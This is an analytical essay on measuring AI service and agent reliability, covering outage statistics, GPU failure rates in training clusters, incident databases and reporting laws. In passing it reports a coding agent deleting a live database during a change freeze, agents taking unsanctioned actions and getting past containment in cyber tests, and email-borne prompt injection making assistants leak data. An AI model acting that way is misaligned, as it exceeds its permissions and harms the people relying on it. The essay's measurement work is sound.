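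Availability figures also depend on a counting rule. Providers such as OpenAI count a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes. Claude had 3,017 minutes of outage in 14 months, nearly all of it partial, which the rule reduces to 983. Its availability is 99.84% under this rule and about 99.5% if every minute counts in full. A customer's experience may differ from the published figures because, according to OpenAI's *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025), the company's figures are averages over all subscription tiers, models and types of error.

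Chu and colleagues recommend a second provider as a backup because they saw no correlation between providers, but their counts leave some doubt. ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude had one, compared with about 3 expected from its overall rate. The difference could be due to chance, the shared weekday pattern, or users of one service moving to the other and overloading it. Notebookcheck (2026) warns that two subscriptions help only if they don't depend on the same things. A second service from the same provider is a much worse backup, since 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services.

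The researchers also suggest using the time patterns to predict incidents, but they do not test a forecast. OpenAI's monthly incident counts correlate with its counts from up to three months earlier. Any series with a rising trend would show this, so the correlation is weak evidence that a forecast would work. A backtest should now take little work, because *FAILS* (Battaglini-Fischer, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that collects and analyses incident reports automatically.

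### Uptime is not correctness

Outage logs can't show how often a model gives false answers, because a service that answers every question promptly but wrongly still has 100% availability. Forecasts of uptime therefore don't predict how often the answers will be correct.

Internal incident logs also reveal little about the quality of a service's answers. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 severe incidents in a language-model service into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, inference engine and operations. Two reviewers can apply these categories consistently (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is about 0.89), but none covers a well-formed but false answer. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) finds that infrastructure is the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's services, which helps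 engineers keep them running but is little help in judging the quality of their output.

Hardware can also keep running while producing wrong results, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions to such corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. These figures include only corruption that someone noticed.

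### Hardware failures and job size

Training a large model usually means running one job on thousands of GPUs, the processors that do the calculations. If one GPU fails, the whole job usually stops and restarts from its last saved state. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) analysed 11 months of logs from two Meta clusters with about 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs, covering 4 million jobs and over 150 million GPU-hours. They counted a job as failed if it stopped because a server failed, or if it stopped within minutes of a serious alarm from an automatic health check.

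If servers fail independently at the same rate, then

mean time to failure = 1 / (number of servers × failures per server per day)

The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. A job on 16,384 GPUs uses 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each, so it should fail 13.3 times a day, or every 1.8 hours. A job on 131,072 GPUs is projected to fail every 0.23 hours, or about every 14 minutes.

Kokolis and colleagues report that the formula closely matches observed failure times for jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs. The failure rate and the observed times come from the same 11 months, so this comparison tests the formula's fit rather than its ability to predict later failures. The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports a time to failure of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, while the formula gives 29 hours. The paper also reports about 10 hours for jobs four times as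 large, which should fail four times as often.

The forecast assumes a stable failure rate, but the larger cluster's monthly average varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days over the year. Depending on the month, the forecast time between failures for 16,384 GPUs would have ranged from 40 minutes to 4.7 hours. Some of the variation came from real problems, such as a driver bug and a burst of network faults on a handful of servers. Better detection also contributed. When engineers added a check for a file storage fault in spring 2024, that fault became one of the main recorded causes of failure, although it had probably been there before.

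A later Meta log provides a better check. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 interruptions of a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. The table converts each rate into a forecast for 100,000 GPUs, again with eight GPUs per server.

| Log | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Time between failures on 100,000 GPUs |
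|---|---|---|
| Larger research cluster | 6.5 | 18 minutes |
| Smaller research cluster | 2.3 | 49 minutes |
| Later job on 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 50 minutes |

Using the larger cluster's rate, an analyst in 2024 would have predicted almost three times as many interruptions as the later job had. The smaller cluster's rate would have been almost exactly right, but the analyst would have had little reason to prefer it, since that cluster mostly ran smaller jobs for vision research. Salpekar and colleagues attribute some of the later job's reliability to earlier repairs and the quick removal of faulty GPUs, which a forecast from the old logs could not have included.

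They give a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, calling it an estimate in one place and production data in another. The rate matches the projection from the larger research cluster, but the match confirms nothing if the rate was estimated from that cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes for the same number of GPUs. The difference matters for design. If each recovery takes 10 minutes, a failure every 18 minutes wastes 56% of the time, and one every 50 minutes wastes 20%.

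These failures are probably not independent either. Of the 678 interruptions, 37 came from numerical errors or silent corruption, and the engineers traced all 37 to seven servers. At the research clusters, one job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times. Removing a few bad machines can therefore improve reliability more than one would expect from the average failure rate.

Even so, these logs are unusually good because exposure is known exactly, failures are frequent, and there is a physical reason for the failure rate to grow with the number of servers.

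### What a rising count can mean

Incident collections lack the exposure that makes those calculations possible. The number of records they gain in a year is roughly

records = amount of use × failures per unit of use × share of failures that someone reports

If the number of records quadruples, it could mean that the failure rate quadrupled, that use quadrupled, or that use and the reporting rate both doubled. Only the first would be bad news about the systems themselves.

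According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the analytics company Ookla counted 6 days of serious disruption across four major AI apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, 39 of them at Claude. A day counts as seriously disrupted if users report more than ten times the app's median daily number of problems. If that median covers the whole study period, an app that gains users can have more disruption days even if it doesn't fail more often.

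Suppose an app's median is 100 reports a day, with ordinary days at 40 early on and 250 later. An outage that multiplies reports by six produces 240 at first, well below the threshold of 1,000, and 1,500 later, so the same kind of outage is counted only in the second year. Claude may well have become less reliable too, but the count can't show whether it did.

The AI Incident Database, the best-known general collection, groups public reports of an event into one incident record. Zheng and colleagues note that it draws mainly on news reports. Its incident count therefore depends partly on what editors find newsworthy. News outlets are less likely to cover a chatbot's tenth invented refund policy than its first, so reporting can fall while failures rise.

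For decades, NASA has run a voluntary system in which pilots and others report aviation safety problems. NASA states that the reports can't be used to estimate how often problems occur or whether they are increasing, but people still use them to find hazards.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled *The Agent Incident Registry*, a collection of incidents involving AI agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidate events. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records, disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Every record has a source and a supporting quotation.

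The registry records whether a real party suffered harm in each case. In one record, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database during a change freeze. In another, researchers showed that an email could make an assistant leak data, but nobody documented a victim.

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in use | 110 | 92 |
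| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported to the vendor or public | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 184 of the 487 records, or 38%, involve real harm. This share depends on what gets published, so it does not measure the chance that an agent failure causes harm. If researchers published another 285 vulnerabilities and demonstrations like the existing ones, the share would drop to 24% without any agent becoming safer. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, and none of the 75 involved real harm. Excluding them raises the share of real-harm records in this group from 24% to 31%.

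Comparisons within the registry are no more reliable. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents, largely because most of the assistant records are vulnerabilities or demonstrations. Among attacks and failures without an attacker, the shares are 6 of 7 (86%) for assistants and 30 of 33 (91%) for autonomous agents. Autonomy may still be dangerous, but these records are little evidence that it is.

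Kumar and colleagues reject using duplicates to estimate how many incidents are missing, because their sources overlap and are not random samples. Ecologists use this method to estimate a fish population from how many marked fish they catch again. With incidents, the duplicates mostly reflect those that are easiest to find, because many sources report a dramatic event and none report a quiet one. Counting is also uneven, since a single record can cover a whole malware campaign.

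The records show that particular failures happen, so they are useful for checking whether a test is missing something. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 test cases for agents. In every case, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. An agent could pass all of them and still delete a database unprompted, and the registry has 92 failures that needed no attacker. If its sources are right, the registry's count of harmful events is also a rough minimum for the true number.

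A second reviewer checked all the labels but could see the first person's decisions, so we don't know how often two people labeling independently would agree. The researchers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which may have affected what they looked for.

### Ten of 122 agent runs

Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of runs, which the registry of 487 events doesn't provide. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *Incident Report* on 4 August 2026. The report covers 122 runs of AI agents in cyber-security tests. Ten of those runs, or 8.2% (95% interval about 4.5% to 14.4%), contained a total of 19 unsanctioned actions.

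Runs are a better unit to count than actions here because the actions clustered. The 19 actions occurred in only 10 of the 122 runs, whereas independent actions would have occurred in about 18. Even if the actions were split as evenly as possible among the ten runs, the variance of the count per run would be about 1.8 times its mean, so a Poisson interval based on 19 actions would be too narrow. The interval for runs is also too narrow if several of the ten runs were dependent because they had the same task or the same flaw in the test set-up.

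The 8.2% comes from tests in which the agents had internet access and the usual safeguards were off, so it is not a deployment rate. Pan and colleagues cite the report alongside other cyber evaluations in which agents got past containment or affected real systems under such conditions. To forecast the rate for ordinary customers, an analyst would need the rate with safeguards on and the share of customers' tasks that resemble the tests.

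The figure would be more useful as a baseline for testing safeguards. If the same 122 tasks were repeated with safeguards on and produced no unsanctioned actions, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such actions would be 2.4% of runs. That is below the whole interval for the original tests, so this result would be good evidence that the safeguards work on tasks of this kind.

### What an agent log should record

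Zhao wants agent logs to record tools, permissions and human help. Pan and colleagues also ask for exposure, severity and corrective actions. The table lists seven fields that matter for forecasting and what the registry has for each.

| Field | Use in a forecast | In the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Task-hours or tool calls | Turns a count into a rate | None |
| Version | Separates the periods before and after an update | System and vendor |
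| Tools | Shows which failures were possible | Tool access unknown for all 487 |
| Permissions | Shows how much harm was possible | Too few sources to analyse |
| Severity | Keeps rare disasters apart from nuisances | Whether real harm occurred |
| Detection method | Shows whether a rise comes from better monitoring | How the event became public |
| Corrective action | Allows a test of whether the repair worked | Outcome of controls missing for 390 |

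To calculate a failure rate for any version or tool, operators have to record successful runs with the same fields as failures. For an agent that changes its own memory or parameters, Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting change as a new version. Otherwise the log would mix different systems under one name.

Permissions affect exposure, which is the number of calls in which a given failure could occur. Suppose an agent makes 200,000 tool calls and wrongly deletes three files, but only 10,000 of the calls had permission to delete anything. The relevant failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If the company then extends that permission to another 90,000 calls of the same kind, it should expect about 30 wrong deletions in the next 200,000 calls, whereas a forecast based on a log that omits permissions would still be three.

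The detection method matters because a new monitor can expose old faults, as it did at the GPU clusters. An operator that adds a monitor in June needs to know which of July's failures it would have missed without that monitor.

### What reporting rules ask for

Reporting rules usually focus on serious events. California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Of the seven fields, the law uses only severity, which determines whether an event qualifies. Officials can use these reports to respond to an emergency, but they can't calculate a failure rate from them, however many they receive.

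New reporting rules can also change the number of recorded incidents. Kumar and colleagues point to a public database of security breaches that carries a warning that it over-represents organisations legally required to disclose breaches. If a state makes agent incidents reportable, its count will rise even if the agents improve.

A regulator can also ask companies to report exposure, meaning how much a system is used, as California does with the test miles of self-driving cars. Companies that run agents could regularly report the total tool calls or task-hours for each version, including periods with no incidents. They may object that this reveals how much business they do. A regulator could keep the totals confidential and publish only the incident rates, but outside researchers couldn't then check those rates.
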